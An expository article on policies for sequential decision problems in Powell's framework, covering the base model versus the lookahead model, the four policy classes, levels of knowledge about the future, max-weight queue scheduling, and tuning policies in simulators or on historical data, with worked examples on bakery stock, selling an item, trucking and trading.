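# Lookahead and policy search in sequential decisions: what each needs to know about the future

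## What is a policy, and what counts as a model of the future?

In a sequential decision problem, someone makes a decision, learns something new, decides again, and so on. A bakery orders loaves each evening, sees the next day's customers, and orders again. The operator of a battery beside a wind farm chooses every hour whether to charge or discharge it, then finds out what happened to the wind, demand and electricity price. Powell (2019), in *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*, counts more than fifteen research communities that work on such problems, including control theory, which grew out of engineering, and reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn by trial and reward.

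A policy is any method that turns what one knows now into a decision now. *Policies*, a page on Powell's website, includes simple rules, neural networks and very large optimisation problems in this category. "Top the shelf up to forty loaves" is a policy. So is a program that forecasts the coming week, works out the best ordering plan for it, and places only tomorrow's order. The program makes an explicit forecast every time it runs. The rule contains no forecast, but somebody had to choose the number forty, and whether forty is a good number depends on what customers tend to do. Both policies therefore rely on assumptions about the future, but these enter in different ways and at different times, and mistaken assumptions also do harm in different ways.

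### The five elements

Powell describes every sequential decision problem with five elements, and his notation is convenient enough to adopt throughout.

The state, $S_t$, is everything known at time $t$ that one needs to make a decision and work out what can follow. In the shop it might just be the number of loaves on the shelf. Powell thinks it is a mistake to stop at physical quantities like this, as people tend to do. In his battery example the state starts as four numbers: the energy stored, the wind farm's output, the demand and the grid price. If the next price depends on the last three prices, all three belong in the state. If the operator receives a rolling forecast of the wind, the forecast belongs there too, because it changes from hour to hour and the operator's beliefs about the next hours depend on it.

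The decision is $x_t$. For the shop, it is the size of the order. For the battery, it is a set of five energy flows among the wind farm, grid, battery and customers.

The exogenous information, $W_{t+1}$, is whatever arrives from outside after the decision, such as the day's demand. In Powell's convention, anything with the subscript $t$ is known at time $t$, so $W_{t+1}$ is unknown when one chooses $x_t$.

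The transition function, $S^M$, is the rule that gives the next state:

$$S_{t+1} = S^M(S_t, x_t, W_{t+1}).$$

For the shop, if the bread keeps, this is $S_{t+1} = \max\{0,\ S_t + x_t - W_{t+1}\}$, which is stock plus order minus demand, but never less than zero.

The last element is the objective. Let $C(S_t, x_t)$ be the contribution, meaning the money or other reward that the decision earns in period $t$. (The shop's takings also depend on the demand that turns up, and in such cases $C$ has $W_{t+1}$ as a third argument.) Write the policy as a function $X^\pi(S_t)$ that takes a state and returns a decision. The label $\pi$ stands for the type of function together with its tunable parameters, which Powell calls $\theta$; in the shop's rule, $\theta$ is forty. The problem is then

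$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left\{\sum_{t=0}^{T} C\big(S_t, X^{\pi}(S_t)\big)\ \Big|\ S_0\right\}.$$

Here $S_0$ is the starting state, $T$ is the last period, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible outcomes of $W_1, \dots, W_T$. The goal is to find the method of deciding that earns the highest total reward on average.

The maximum is over policies rather than decisions because the shop faces uncertainty. The right order for Thursday depends on Wednesday's customers, so the shop can only choose a function ahead of time. Without uncertainty, it could write down the best order for every day of the year in advance. The average can rarely be calculated exactly, so the usual substitute is to simulate the policy over many random sequences of $W$ and average the totals.

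### The base model and the lookahead model

People use the word "model" for two different things, which causes a lot of confusion. The distinction comes from *Clearing the Jungle of Stochastic Optimization* (Powell, 2014). The base model is the problem one is trying to solve, and it consists of the objective above, the transition function, and some source of sequences $W_1, \dots, W_T$. It is used to judge policies, and in practice it is usually a simulator. The lookahead model is a simplified model of the future that some policies solve each time they make a decision.

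To keep the two apart, Powell puts a tilde on everything inside the lookahead model and gives it two time indices. The symbol $\tilde{x}_{tt'}$ is the decision for time $t'$ in a plan made at time $t$. If the baker plans the week on Monday, the order planned for Thursday is $\tilde{x}_{\text{Mon},\text{Thu}}$. The baker never carries out that order as such, because on Tuesday the baker makes a new plan with a new figure for Thursday.

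Lookahead models are nearly always cruder than base models because they have to be solved repeatedly. A base model might run in five-minute steps and the lookahead model in hourly steps. A reservoir manager who cares about the next ten years might plan only one year ahead. Very often, a single forecast replaces the full range of possible futures.

Any of these shortcuts may be harmless or may hurt performance, and solving the lookahead model more carefully won't show which. Suppose the baker's plan assumes that demand will equal its average every day. The best plan under that assumption keeps no spare loaves, because they would go to waste, so the shop runs out on every busy day. This is why Powell insists that the optimal solution of a lookahead model is, with rare exceptions, not an optimal policy, and that one must test the policy in the base model. In 2014 he found a lot of work on how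 well people solved lookahead models and very little on how well the resulting policies performed. In *A Universal Framework for Sequential Decision Problems* (2023), written for INFORMS, the professional society of operations researchers, he still listed treating an optimal lookahead solution as an optimal policy as a common mistake.

The base model is also an approximation. Powell's 2014 tutorial leaves its accuracy to whoever built it and gives the algorithm designer the job of finding the best policy for the model as it stands. That division seems fair for designing algorithms, but it covers only one of two sources of error. The lookahead model can differ from the base model, and the base model can differ from the world. Anyone with a computer can measure how much the first difference worsens the policy's performance, but the effect of the second shows up only in the field or when someone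 builds a better simulator.

### Two families and four classes

Powell sorts policies into two families with two classes in each.

The first family is policy search, which means choosing a form of policy and tuning its parameters until it works well over time.

- A policy function approximation (PFA) is a rule or formula that gives the decision directly, like the forty-loaf rule.
- A cost function approximation (CFA) is an optimisation problem for the present decision with tuned adjustments to its costs or constraints, like an airline schedule with some slack added in case of bad weather.

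The second family is lookahead, which means choosing each decision by estimating its later consequences.

- A policy based on a value function approximation (VFA) adds to the immediate reward an estimate of how good it is to be in the state that follows.
- A direct lookahead approximation (DLA) optimises over an explicit model of the coming periods and carries out only the first decision.

Powell claims that these classes, with their hybrids, cover every method that anyone has used or will invent. The claim is strong, but the classes are so broad that it is hard to refute, and little here depends on it. The borders between the classes are less sharp than the list suggests. Powell points out that one can keep a VFA policy's formula but adjust its coefficients by simulation until the policy earns more. The coefficients then no longer estimate the value of anything, and he reclassifies the policy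 as a CFA. Two policies with the same formula could therefore belong to different classes, depending on how their coefficients were set.

### How much can one know about the future?

Knowledge of the future ranges from a bare minimum to a complete mathematical description. Researchers in reinforcement learning and planning usually discuss it as "access" to the environment, and they divide it into grades in slightly different ways. Five grades are enough for most purposes.

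1. Live experience only. One acts, sees what happens, and has to carry on from there. In the harshest version, which Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, call "continuing", the agent "only lives once". In the milder version the world goes back to a starting state after each episode, as when a new game begins.
2. Recorded histories. One has a file of past situations, decisions and outcomes, and no way of adding to it.
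3. A simulator that runs forward from the start. One supplies a policy and gets back a complete run. To look again at something that happened in period 7, one has to start over and hope to arrive at the same place.
4. A simulator that can restart from any state. One sets the stock to 12 and tries an order of 20, then sets it back to 12 and tries 30. A weaker version can return only to states it has already visited. This is easy to arrange with most simulators, by saving a copy of the simulator's state, as *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) notes.
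5. Explicit equations and probabilities. One has the transition function and the distribution of $W$ as formulas, and can calculate an average outcome without sampling.

The list is a ranking because, for most of it, a person with a higher grade of access can imitate a lower one. Someone who has the probabilities can draw samples from them, and someone with a restartable simulator can choose to run it only from the start. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument and adds that the higher grades are harder to obtain. Explicit probabilities are typically the hardest to get, while live experience is available to anyone who can act in the world.

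Li (2025) proved in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that the gap between the third and fourth grades can greatly change how many samples a learner needs to find a nearly best policy within a given set. With a restartable simulator, the worst-case number depends on a single measure of the set's complexity, the "spanning capacity". Li constructed a set of policies for which a learner that can only run forward from the start needs more samples than any polynomial in that measure.

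Recorded histories, the second grade, fit the ranking badly. They are worse than the first grade in that a live learner can try something new, but sometimes they are nearly as good as a simulator. *Policies* explains that testing policies on historical sequences requires the assumption that $W_{t+1}$ does not depend on present or past decisions. If that holds and the transition function is known, one can replay the same history against any policy. For the baker, demand doesn't depend on how many loaves the shop ordered and the stock arithmetic is simple, so a year of daily demand records is enough to test every rule from ten loaves to a hundred. The records must show demand, because sales understate it on days when the shop sold out. By contrast, a battery large enough to move the grid price changes later prices through its purchases. The price record therefore reflects what its operator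 did, and is a poor guide to what would have followed from other decisions.

The baker's case also shows that a person can know one part of a problem exactly and another hardly at all. The baker knows the stock equation but may know almost nothing about the distribution of demand. People who say they "have a model" may mean only one of these parts.

### When is the knowledge needed?

For any policy, one can ask which grade of knowledge about the future it requires, and whether it requires that knowledge when deciding or earlier, when tuning.

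Tuning the forty-loaf rule might take a simulator and thousands of simulated days, but using it each evening only requires checking the shelf. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same separation, letting the learner restart a simulator during training but requiring the finished policy to run without one. A direct lookahead, by contrast, may need no tuning, but it needs a model of the future every evening, one that can start from that evening's stock and give an answer before the order is due.

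Moerland and colleagues describe a related contrast between "local" solutions, which are computed for the current situation and then discarded, and "global" solutions, which are stored for all situations. This contrast doesn't exactly match Powell's two families. A VFA policy belongs to the lookahead family, but its value estimates are global and normally computed long before use. So a policy's family doesn't determine when it needs its knowledge, and this has to be checked for each class.

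### Two problems to test the ideas on

The linear-quadratic problem is the standard case in which exact answers exist. The state and the decision are lists of numbers, the dynamics are linear, $S_{t+1} = A S_t + B x_t + W_{t+1}$, and the noise $W_{t+1}$ averages zero. The aim is to minimise the expected total of a quadratic cost, $S_t^\top Q S_t + x_t^\top R x_t$, where $A$, $B$, $Q$ and $R$ are known matrices. (In the objective above, $C$ is minus this cost.) An example is holding an aircraft level against gusts, with penalties for drifting and for working the controls hard. The best policy is then exactly linear, $x_t = K_t S_t$, and the matrix $K_t$ can be calculated in advance. Powell warns that this result depends on the problem's special structure, including the absence of any limits on the decision. The baker's stock equation doesn't fit, because stock can't go below zero.

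The second problem is smaller, and every method can be applied to it. A seller has one item and will receive three offers, one at a time. Each offer is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, regardless of the earlier offers. The seller must accept or refuse each offer on the spot, can't go back to a refused offer, and must take the third if the first two were refused. This is a small case of a problem that *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers* (Katriel, 2025) treats as a classic of optimal stopping. *A Stopping Game on Zero-Sum Sequences* (Dumitrescu and Sagdeev, 2024) traces the version with uniform draws to the mathematician Leo Moser.

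In Powell's notation, time runs over $t = 1, 2, 3$. While the item is unsold, the state $S_t$ is the current offer, $W_t$, and the number of offers remaining, $3 - t$. The decision $x_t$ is 1 to accept and 0 to refuse, with $x_3 = 1$ if the item is still unsold. The contribution is $W_t x_t$, so the seller earns only the accepted offer. Refusing leads to a state with a new offer, and accepting ends the problem.

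Because the offers arrive regardless of what the seller does, the example can illustrate every level of knowledge about the future. A first-time seller has only live experience, a dealer with a file of old offers can test any rule on them, and someone who has been told that the offers are uniformly distributed knows the probabilities. We can also easily give one of these sellers a wrong belief about the offers and see how much worse they do.

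The best policy averages 89/128, or about 0.695. A seller who always takes the first offer averages 0.5, and one who could see all three offers beforehand and pick the highest would average 0.75.

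## How can a policy decide without looking ahead?

Both policy-search classes need little computation at decision time. A PFA only requires evaluating a formula, and *Policies* notes that it is the only one of the four classes that contains no optimisation problem. A CFA requires solving an optimisation problem, but only for the present decision.

### Rules and formulas

The baker's forty-loaf rule in symbols is

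$$X(S_t \mid \theta) = \max\{0,\ \theta - S_t\},$$

so with $\theta = 40$ and 12 loaves left, the order is 28. According to Powell and Ghadimi (2022), in *The Parametric Cost Function Approximation*, researchers have studied order-up-to rules since 1960. A common variant has two parameters, a low level that triggers an order and a higher level to fill up to. This suits a shop that pays for each delivery and so would rather place a few large orders.

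*Policy function approximations (PFAs)*, on Powell's website, gives the example of trading electricity with a battery using two price thresholds. The operator buys when the price is below $\theta^{\text{low}}$, sells when it is above $\theta^{\text{high}}$, and otherwise does nothing. Raising $\theta^{\text{high}}$ earns more per sale, but the battery sits full for longer while the operator waits for a price spike. Whether the wait is worth it depends on how often spikes come, which the rule accounts for only through its thresholds.

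A linear rule adds up several pieces of information, each with its own weight:

$$X(S_t \mid \theta) = \sum_{f} \theta_f\, \phi_f(S_t).$$

Each $\phi_f$ is a feature, a number computed from the state. For the baker, the features might be the stock on the shelf, yesterday's demand, and an indicator that is 1 if tomorrow is a Saturday and 0 otherwise. Engineers use a linear rule called a PID controller to hold a machine at a set point, as a car's cruise control holds a speed. Its features are the present error, the error accumulated so far, and how fast the error is changing. The best policy for the linear-quadratic problem, $x_t = K_t S_t$, is also a linear rule.

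The formula need not be linear. Powell and Ghadimi give a bidding rule for online advertisements that passes a weighted sum $u$ through $e^u/(1+e^u)$, which keeps the bid between 0 and 1. A neural network is a much more complex formula that takes the state as input and outputs the decision, and $\theta$ may consist of millions of numbers. Powell and Ghadimi compare choosing the formula to choosing a model in statistics, where a person picks the form and an algorithm fits the parameters.

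They also say that nobody could use a PFA to dispatch a fleet of trucks or schedule a factory's machines, because such a formula typically outputs one number or a short list. Suppose a trucking company has two drivers and two loads. Driver 1 would earn it \$500 on load A and \$480 on load B, and driver 2 would earn \$450 on A and \$100 on B. A formula that scores each driver separately sends both to A. The best plan sends driver 1 to B and driver 2 to A, for \$930, and finding it requires considering the drivers together. With a thousand drivers, and limits on hours and delivery times, a formula would have to produce thousands of numbers that all fit together.

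A neural network can probably make some large decisions, since a large decision can be split into a series of small ones that the network makes in turn. But the small decisions still have to be compatible with each other, and optimisation software already ensures that very well.

### Optimising the present, with adjustments

A CFA leaves that work to the software and tunes what goes into it. Powell and Ghadimi write the general form for minimising costs. For maximising contributions it is

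$$X^{\text{CFA}}(S_t \mid \theta) = \arg\max_{x \,\in\, \mathcal{X}_t(\theta)} \bar{C}(S_t, x \mid \theta),$$

where "arg max" means the decision $x$ that gives the largest value. The parameters can enter in two places. One is the objective $\bar{C}$, which may be the true contribution plus a weighted correction,

$$\bar{C}(S_t, x \mid \theta) = C(S_t, x) + \sum_f \theta_f\, \phi_f(S_t, x).$$

The other is $\mathcal{X}_t(\theta)$, the set of decisions allowed. If the original constraints are $A_t x = b_t$ and $0 \le x \le u_t$, the adjusted ones might be

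$$A_t x = \theta^b \odot b_t + \theta^c, \qquad \theta^{\ell} \le x \le u_t - \theta^u,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In words, one can scale or shift a requirement, keep some capacity back, or insist on a minimum.

**Upper confidence bounding.** This is the one CFA with a large academic literature. It applies to choosing repeatedly among alternatives whose merits one learns only by trying them, which researchers call the multi-armed bandit problem. For each alternative $x$ one keeps an estimate $\bar\mu_x$ of its performance and a standard deviation $\bar\sigma_x$ that measures how uncertain the estimate is. The policy, in a version called interval estimation, is

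$$X(S_t \mid \theta) = \arg\max_x\ \big(\bar\mu_x + \theta\, \bar\sigma_x\big).$$

Suppose an advertiser expects 10 clicks per thousand views from advertisement A, with a standard deviation of 1, and 9 clicks from B, with a standard deviation of 3. With $\theta = 0$, the advertiser shows A and keeps showing it unless the estimate for A drops below 9, even if B is better. With $\theta = 1.7$, A scores 11.7 and B scores 14.1, so the advertiser tries B.

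The advertiser then updates its beliefs using the standard formulas, which Powell (2020) sets out in *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*. Suppose the trial of B gives 6 clicks and its noise has a standard deviation of 3. The old estimate and the new result get equal weight, so the estimate for B becomes 7.5 and its standard deviation falls to about 2.1. B now scores 11.1, and the advertiser goes back to A. If the trial had given 12 clicks, B would have scored 14.1 again and stayed ahead of A.

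The advertiser never works out what a trial might reveal or how the result might change later choices. The term $\theta\bar\sigma_x$ replaces that calculation. In an example in *Cost function approximations (CFAs)*, another page on Powell's site, the loss is smallest at $\theta \approx 1.7$ and much larger at $\theta = 0$. Researchers have also proved regret bounds for policies of this kind, which limit how much they lose compared with always choosing the best alternative. Powell and Ghadimi call these a rare case of provable guarantees for a CFA. The policies still aren't optimal, partly because the formula doesn't include the number of trials left. Exploring is worth more with ten thousand views to come than with ten, but a single $\theta$ is tuned for a particular campaign length.

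To see an adjusted objective in a larger problem, we can add a load C in a remote town to the earlier example with two truck drivers. C is worth \$300 with driver 1 and \$50 with driver 2. The most profitable assignment today is still the \$930 one, which leaves C behind. The company can hold C and hope that a better-placed driver turns up, but if drivers seldom pass through that town, C will be left behind again tomorrow and the day after.

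Powell and Ghadimi's remedy is an artificial bonus for waiting. Let $c_{td\ell}$ be the profit from giving load $\ell$ to driver $d$ at time $t$, let $x_{td\ell}$ be 1 for the pairs chosen and 0 otherwise, and let $\tau_{t\ell}$ be how long the load has waited. The policy is

$$X(S_t \mid \theta) = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{d}\sum_{\ell} \big(c_{td\ell} + \theta\, \tau_{t\ell}\big)\, x_{td\ell},$$

with each driver taking at most one load and each load going to at most one driver. (They print it as a minimisation with the bonus subtracted, which would be right if $c$ were a cost.) If C has waited ten hours, A and B are new, and $\theta$ is \$20 an hour, then C counts as \$500 with driver 1. Sending driver 1 to C and driver 2 to A now scores \$950 and beats the old plan. The company really earns \$750 today, so it gives up \$180 to move a load that might otherwise never move. Any $\theta$ above \$18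 an hour has this effect. The optimisation contains no estimate of when drivers will next visit the town.

*A cost function approximation method for dynamic vehicle routing* (2024) applies the same idea to vehicles that carry orders between factories. It adds two penalties to the objective, one for the time vehicles spend queueing at factories and one for idle vehicles. The queueing penalty matters when there are many more vehicles than the factories have room to serve. The idle-vehicle penalty was added because how the first orders were assigned could considerably affect later delivery times.

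**Slack and reserves.** Adjusted constraints are the most common CFAs in industry, where people often don't think of them as policies. An airline's scheduling model uses a single flying time for each flight, which Powell describes setting at the $\theta$-percentile of the travel times. If 80% of flights on a route take less than two hours and twenty minutes, $\theta = 80$ gives a schedule that allows two hours and twenty minutes. Electricity grid operators require enough capacity to meet demand even if the largest generator fails. Hospitals keep a stock of O-negative blood because it can be given to almost any patient. Powell's web page *The parametric cost function approximation* gives the everyday example of taking the route a navigation system recommends and leaving ten minutes early.

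The optimisation in such a policy treats the flying time or the demand as certain, and the margin protects against the possibility that it isn't. The problem stays as easy to solve as it was without the margin. However, Powell and Ghadimi concede that somebody needs to know beforehand how uncertainty should change the solution. If an airline pads its flights but overlooks the limits on crews' working hours, it has put slack in the wrong place, and tuning $\theta$ can't correct that. Some of these examples, such as tomorrow's generator plan, also optimise over several periods, so strictly they combine a CFA with a lookahead.

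### A forecast can be an input

A policy without lookahead can still use forecasts, because a forecast can be part of the state, like the wind forecast in the battery example. The baker could replace "top up to forty" with "top up to 1.15 times tomorrow's forecast demand". With a forecast of 60 for Saturday, the target is 69 loaves. The new rule is still a PFA, and the forecast enters the formula just as the stock does.

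In some problems, a rule can't work well without a forecast. Powell's web page gives the example of an energy system with a battery. Demand peaks at the same hours every day, so a rule can handle it without a forecast by using a separate parameter for each hour. But the wind peaks at a different hour each day, and the forecast of that peak changes hourly. Parameters fixed in advance can't capture this, so the policy has to use the current forecasts.

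The baker's rule doesn't simulate what follows from the decision, however many forecasts it uses. The forecast of 60 is the same whether the baker orders 20 loaves or 200. A lookahead would take each possible order, use the transition function to work out the stock it leaves on Saturday night, plan Sunday's order from there, and compare the results.

### Queues without arrival rates

All the policies so far have parameters whose good values depend on what the future tends to bring. In one important class of problems, a policy needs neither a forecast nor tuning. Tassiulas and Ephremides found it while studying radio networks, and published it in *Stability Properties of Constrained Queueing Systems and Scheduling Policies for Maximum Throughput* (1992).

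In a radio network, messages queue at each link, and links that interfere with one another can't transmit at the same time. In each time slot a controller chooses a schedule, meaning a set of links that can transmit together. Let $Q_j$ be the number of messages waiting in queue $j$, let $\mu_j$ be the average number it clears per slot when active, and let $\sigma_j$ be 1 if the schedule activates it and 0 if not. The max-weight rule picks the schedule with the largest value of

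$$\sum_j \mu_j\, Q_j\, \sigma_j.$$

Suppose three links lie in a row, and each can clear one message per slot. Links 1 and 3 can transmit together, but link 2 must transmit alone. With queues of 4, 7 and 5, the outer pair scores 4 + 5 = 9 and the middle link scores 7, so the outer pair transmits even though the middle queue is the longest. If the middle queue were 10, link 2 would transmit first.

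The guarantee is stability, meaning roughly that the queues don't grow without limit. In the example, some policy can keep them stable if the arrival rate on link 2 plus the larger of the other two rates is below one message per slot. Max-weight keeps them stable in every such case.

Walton (2013), in *Stability of MaxWeight-(α, g)*, points out that a controller that knew the arrival rates could easily keep the queues stable. If messages arrive at rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, it can activate the two outer links together in a random 65% of slots and the middle link in the rest, and every queue has capacity to spare. If the rates then change to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3 but the split stays the same, the middle link still clears only 0.35 messages per slot, so its queue grows by 0.25 messages per slot indefinitely. Activating the outer links in 35% of slots and the middle link in 65% would have prevented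 this. Max-weight keeps the queues stable in both cases with the same rule.

The reason is surprisingly simple. Walton and Xu (2021), in *Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues*, sketch a proof that treats the queues as continuous quantities, and the same argument works slot by slot. Add up the squares of the queue lengths, $L = \sum_j Q_j^2$, and suppose for simplicity that every $\mu_j$ is 1. If $a_j$ messages arrive in queue $j$ and $\sigma_j$ leave, its square changes by $2Q_j(a_j - \sigma_j) + (a_j - \sigma_j)^2$. The last term can't exceed some fixed size, so, writing $\bar a_j$ for the average arrivals, the average change in $L$ is at most

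$$2\sum_j Q_j(\bar a_j - \sigma_j) + K$$

for some constant $K$.

Now suppose stability is possible with a little room to spare. Then some mixture of schedules serves every queue at a rate $s_j$ of at least $\bar a_j + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Max-weight chooses the schedule with the largest $\sum_j Q_j \sigma_j$. The largest value is at least as big as the average over any mixture, so $\sum_j Q_j\sigma_j \ge \sum_j Q_j s_j$. Substituting this in, the average change in $L$ is at most

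$$K - 2\varepsilon \sum_j Q_j.$$

Once the queues hold more than $K/2\varepsilon$ messages in total, $L$ tends to fall. The right mixture of schedules depends on the arrival rates, but the controller doesn't need to find it, because the max-weight schedule scores at least as well as every mixture.

Walton and Xu add that the arrival rates may vary over time, even if an adversary chooses them, as long as the average arrivals in each slot stay within what the network can handle. The controller has to know the present queues, the possible schedules and the service rates, so any unknown service rates have to be learned. *Dynamic Server Allocation to Parallel Queues with Randomly Varying Connectivity* deals with one server whose connections to the queues come and go at random, as happens with mobile phones. Its rule depends only on which queues are connected now and how long they are, so the controller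 doesn't need to predict future connections either.

Max-weight has the form of a CFA because it optimises the present decision with an artificial objective, but it has no $\theta$ to tune. The queue lengths act much like the waiting bonus for trucks, since a neglected queue gains weight until it is served. Max-weight could also be classed as a VFA by treating $-L$ as the value of a state, although $L$ is used to prove stability and doesn't estimate any future cost.

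For the same reason, stable queues can still be long. In the three-link example, a lone message on the middle link has a weight of 1, and if no others join it, it waits until the outer queues have almost emptied, which may take a very long time on a busy network. *Finite-Time Minimax Bounds and an Optimal Lyapunov Policy in Queueing Control* (Liu, Tan and Xu, 2025) traces some unnecessary queueing to the term $(a_j - \sigma_j)^2$, which max-weight ignores. In the paper's examples with very unequal service capacities, the total queue under max-weight grows like the square root of time over some range, even though nothing in the system is random. The paper's own policy takes both terms into account, holds the total queue constant in the same cases, and keeps the stability guarantee.

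A more basic limit is that the set of possible schedules must not depend on earlier decisions. Radio links are all available again in the next slot, but a taxi that a ride-hailing platform sends to the airport is unavailable for half an hour and then reappears at the airport. *Markov Decision Processing Networks* (Bhambay, Vasantam and Walton, 2025) gives a counterexample in which max-weight fails to keep such a system stable although another policy could. The paper's replacement policy still weights each queue by its length and needs no arrival rates, which its decisions don't affect. But it has to optimise the long-run service that the system can deliver, using a model of how each assignment changes what is available later.

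### One threshold for three offers

The seller with three offers can use a PFA with one parameter, $t$. The seller accepts the first or second offer if it is at least $t$, and otherwise takes the third.

The first offer is acceptable with probability $1 - t$, and acceptable offers average $(1+t)/2$, so it contributes $(1-t^2)/2$ to the seller's average. With probability $t$ the seller goes on to the second offer, which is worth the same again. With probability $t^2$ the seller reaches the third, which averages $1/2$. Altogether,

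$$\frac{1-t^2}{2} + t\cdot\frac{1-t^2}{2} + \frac{t^2}{2} = \frac{1 + t - t^3}{2}.$$

This is largest where $1 - 3t^2 = 0$, at $t = 1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.577$, which gives an average of about 0.6925. The best possible policy gets 0.6953, so the rule falls short by about 0.4%. It falls short because it uses the same threshold whether one or two more offers are to come, though a seller should be choosier with two. A rule with a separate threshold for each offer would close the gap.

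A CFA gives the same rule. The seller chooses $x_t$ to maximise $W_t x_t + \theta(1 - x_t)$, where $\theta$ is an artificial bonus for refusing. The seller then accepts exactly when the offer is at least $\theta$, so the best bonus is again 0.577. With either version, the seller needs to know only the present offer and whether it is the last. Knowing that offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 was necessary only earlier, to choose 0.577.

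## How do tuned parameters come to reflect the future?

The seller's threshold of 0.577 is right only for offers spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the offers ran from 0 to 2, the best threshold would be twice as high. Powell and Ghadimi describe policy search as moving the modelling of uncertainty from the lookahead model to the base model, so assumptions such as the range of offers enter the policy through tuning.

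The seller could find 0.577 with calculus because the offers followed a simple formula. Usually one has to run the policy many times and average the totals instead. If $\hat F_n(\theta)$ is the total reward in run $n$, the estimate from $N$ runs is

$$\bar F(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \hat F_n(\theta),$$

and tuning means looking for the $\theta$ with the highest average. The runs can come from a simulator, from recorded history, or from using the policy for real.

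### Tuning in a simulator

The hardest part of building a simulator is often generating the sequence $W_1, \dots, W_T$. According to Powell's (2019) lecture slides *Stochastic Optimization and Learning*, the sequence should reproduce how much a quantity varies at any one time and how its values are correlated over time and across places.

The correlations matter because a policy's parameters depend on them. Suppose a wind farm falls 10 megawatts short of its forecast in a fifth of all hours. A battery needs 10 megawatt-hours to cover each shortfall if it lasts one hour, but 60 if the shortfalls come in six-hour spells. The hourly errors can have the same distribution in both cases, so a simulator that gets only this distribution right could lead to a reserve that is far too small. Powell had this problem with data from wind farms in the area of PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States.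 Standard time-series models reproduced the longer-term behaviour poorly. A model that tracked whether the wind was above or below its forecast, and whether the spell was short, medium or long, seemed to work better.

A simulator used for tuning can be much more detailed than a lookahead model, because it only has to be run forward under a given policy. Suppose the baker chooses among 20 order sizes each evening and demand takes one of 20 values. Simulating a week under the forty-loaf rule takes seven orders and seven random draws. Optimising the week by brute force means considering 400 combinations of order and demand for each day, or about $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ paths. Better methods greatly reduce this number when the state is just the number of loaves, because many paths lead to the same stock. But if the state also includes the age of each loaf, the weather forecast and the deliveries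 on their way, few paths lead to the same state, so these methods help much less. In the simulator, each of these details adds only a little arithmetic per day.

Powell and Ghadimi discuss forecasts that change every hour. A simulator can update them by adding a random change, whereas a full lookahead would have to plan for all the ways its forecasts might change. The simulator can also let new information depend on earlier decisions. Many lookahead models leave out this dependence so that they can be solved.

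Sometimes even running a simulation forward is too slow. Savorgnan, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management*, wanted to learn a policy for placing stock among Amazon's warehouses. Running the company's own software, which decides which warehouse serves each order, would give a very faithful simulation. But learning the policy could take billions of runs, and the software was too slow and compute-intensive for that. They trained a neural network to imitate it, which is faster but reintroduces some approximation.

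### Tuning on recorded history

Replaying recorded demands or prices avoids having to model how they change over time, but it assumes that decisions don't affect them.

In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) assumed that demand, suppliers' delivery times, purchase costs and selling prices did not depend on how much Amazon ordered. They could include selling prices because Amazon largely matches its competitors' prices. Under this assumption, they could test any ordering policy on each product's history.

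The old policy can still leave gaps in the record. Sales equal demand only when there is enough stock, so Madeka and colleagues used visits to a product's web page to estimate the missing demand. If 60 visits while the product was in stock led to 6 sales, then 40 visits while it was out of stock would probably have led to 4 more, so estimated demand is 10. Delivery times may also be missing for weeks when the company ordered nothing.

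The file of old offers has the same problem if each item's record ends when the item was sold. Suppose a dealer used a threshold of 0.5. We can use the file to test a threshold of 0.4, because the dealer would never have waited longer with it. We can't test 0.6, because when the dealer accepted 0.55, the file doesn't include the next offer.

A complete record can also fail to show how the system would behave under a different policy. In an example from Savorgnan and colleagues, a retailer keeps ten units in New York and none in Los Angeles. Four customers in Los Angeles order one each, and the retailer ships all four units across the country at high cost. A proposed policy would keep five units in each city, but the history contains no examples of that placement. Faster delivery might also have persuaded more people in Los Angeles to buy, so the recorded demand may partly reflect the old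 placement.

### A buyer who moves the price

Replaying stock prices is popular in finance. Powell lists stock prices as unaffected by one's actions "if we are a small player", but for a large buyer, replay can produce a badly wrong parameter.

Suppose a share costs \$100, has a daily volatility of 2%, and trades a million times a day. A trader has a signal that correctly predicts a price of \$100.60 tomorrow. The one parameter to tune is the number of shares to buy when the signal appears. In a simple replay, every share costs \$100 and earns 60 cents, however many the trader buys. An order for 300,000 shares appears to earn \$180,000, and an order for 600,000 appears to earn twice as much, so the tuning always favours the largest order allowed.

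In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) measured how large orders move prices, using almost eight years of data on all the accounts trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. On average, an order for a fraction $q$ of a day's volume moved the price by about $0.842\sqrt{q}$ times the daily volatility. For 300,000 of our shares, that is about 92 cents. If the price climbs along the same curve while the trader buys, the average share costs about 61 cents more than the starting price. If this effect has worn off by tomorrow and the price is \$100.60 as predicted, the trader loses about \$4,500. The most profitable order would be about 127,000 shares, earning around \$25,000.

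Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, found the same pattern in a simulated stock market. They varied the limit on how large a position a trading strategy could build up. Profit kept rising with the limit when the simulator left out the lasting effect of trades on prices, but levelled off or fell beyond a certain point when the simulator included it.

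Inserting the test orders into the recorded market doesn't fully solve the problem. In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) replayed real orders for a stock and added their own, some ten times the quantity available at the best price. The price jumped, then drifted back towards its recorded path because the recorded orders kept arriving unchanged. In a simulation with 100 simple trading programs that could react, the price settled at a new level. They thought this was closer to existing models of price impact, but cautioned that nobody can observe how the real market would have moved without the order.

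Tuning correctly requires a model in which the trader's own orders move prices, so that prices rise during a purchase and partly fall back afterwards. The best evidence for the size of this effect is the trader's own past orders, if they varied enough. Powell gives a similar model for a battery, in which the next electricity price depends on the last three prices and on the battery's own purchases, multiplied by a coefficient. An operator who has always bought the same amount can't estimate that coefficient.

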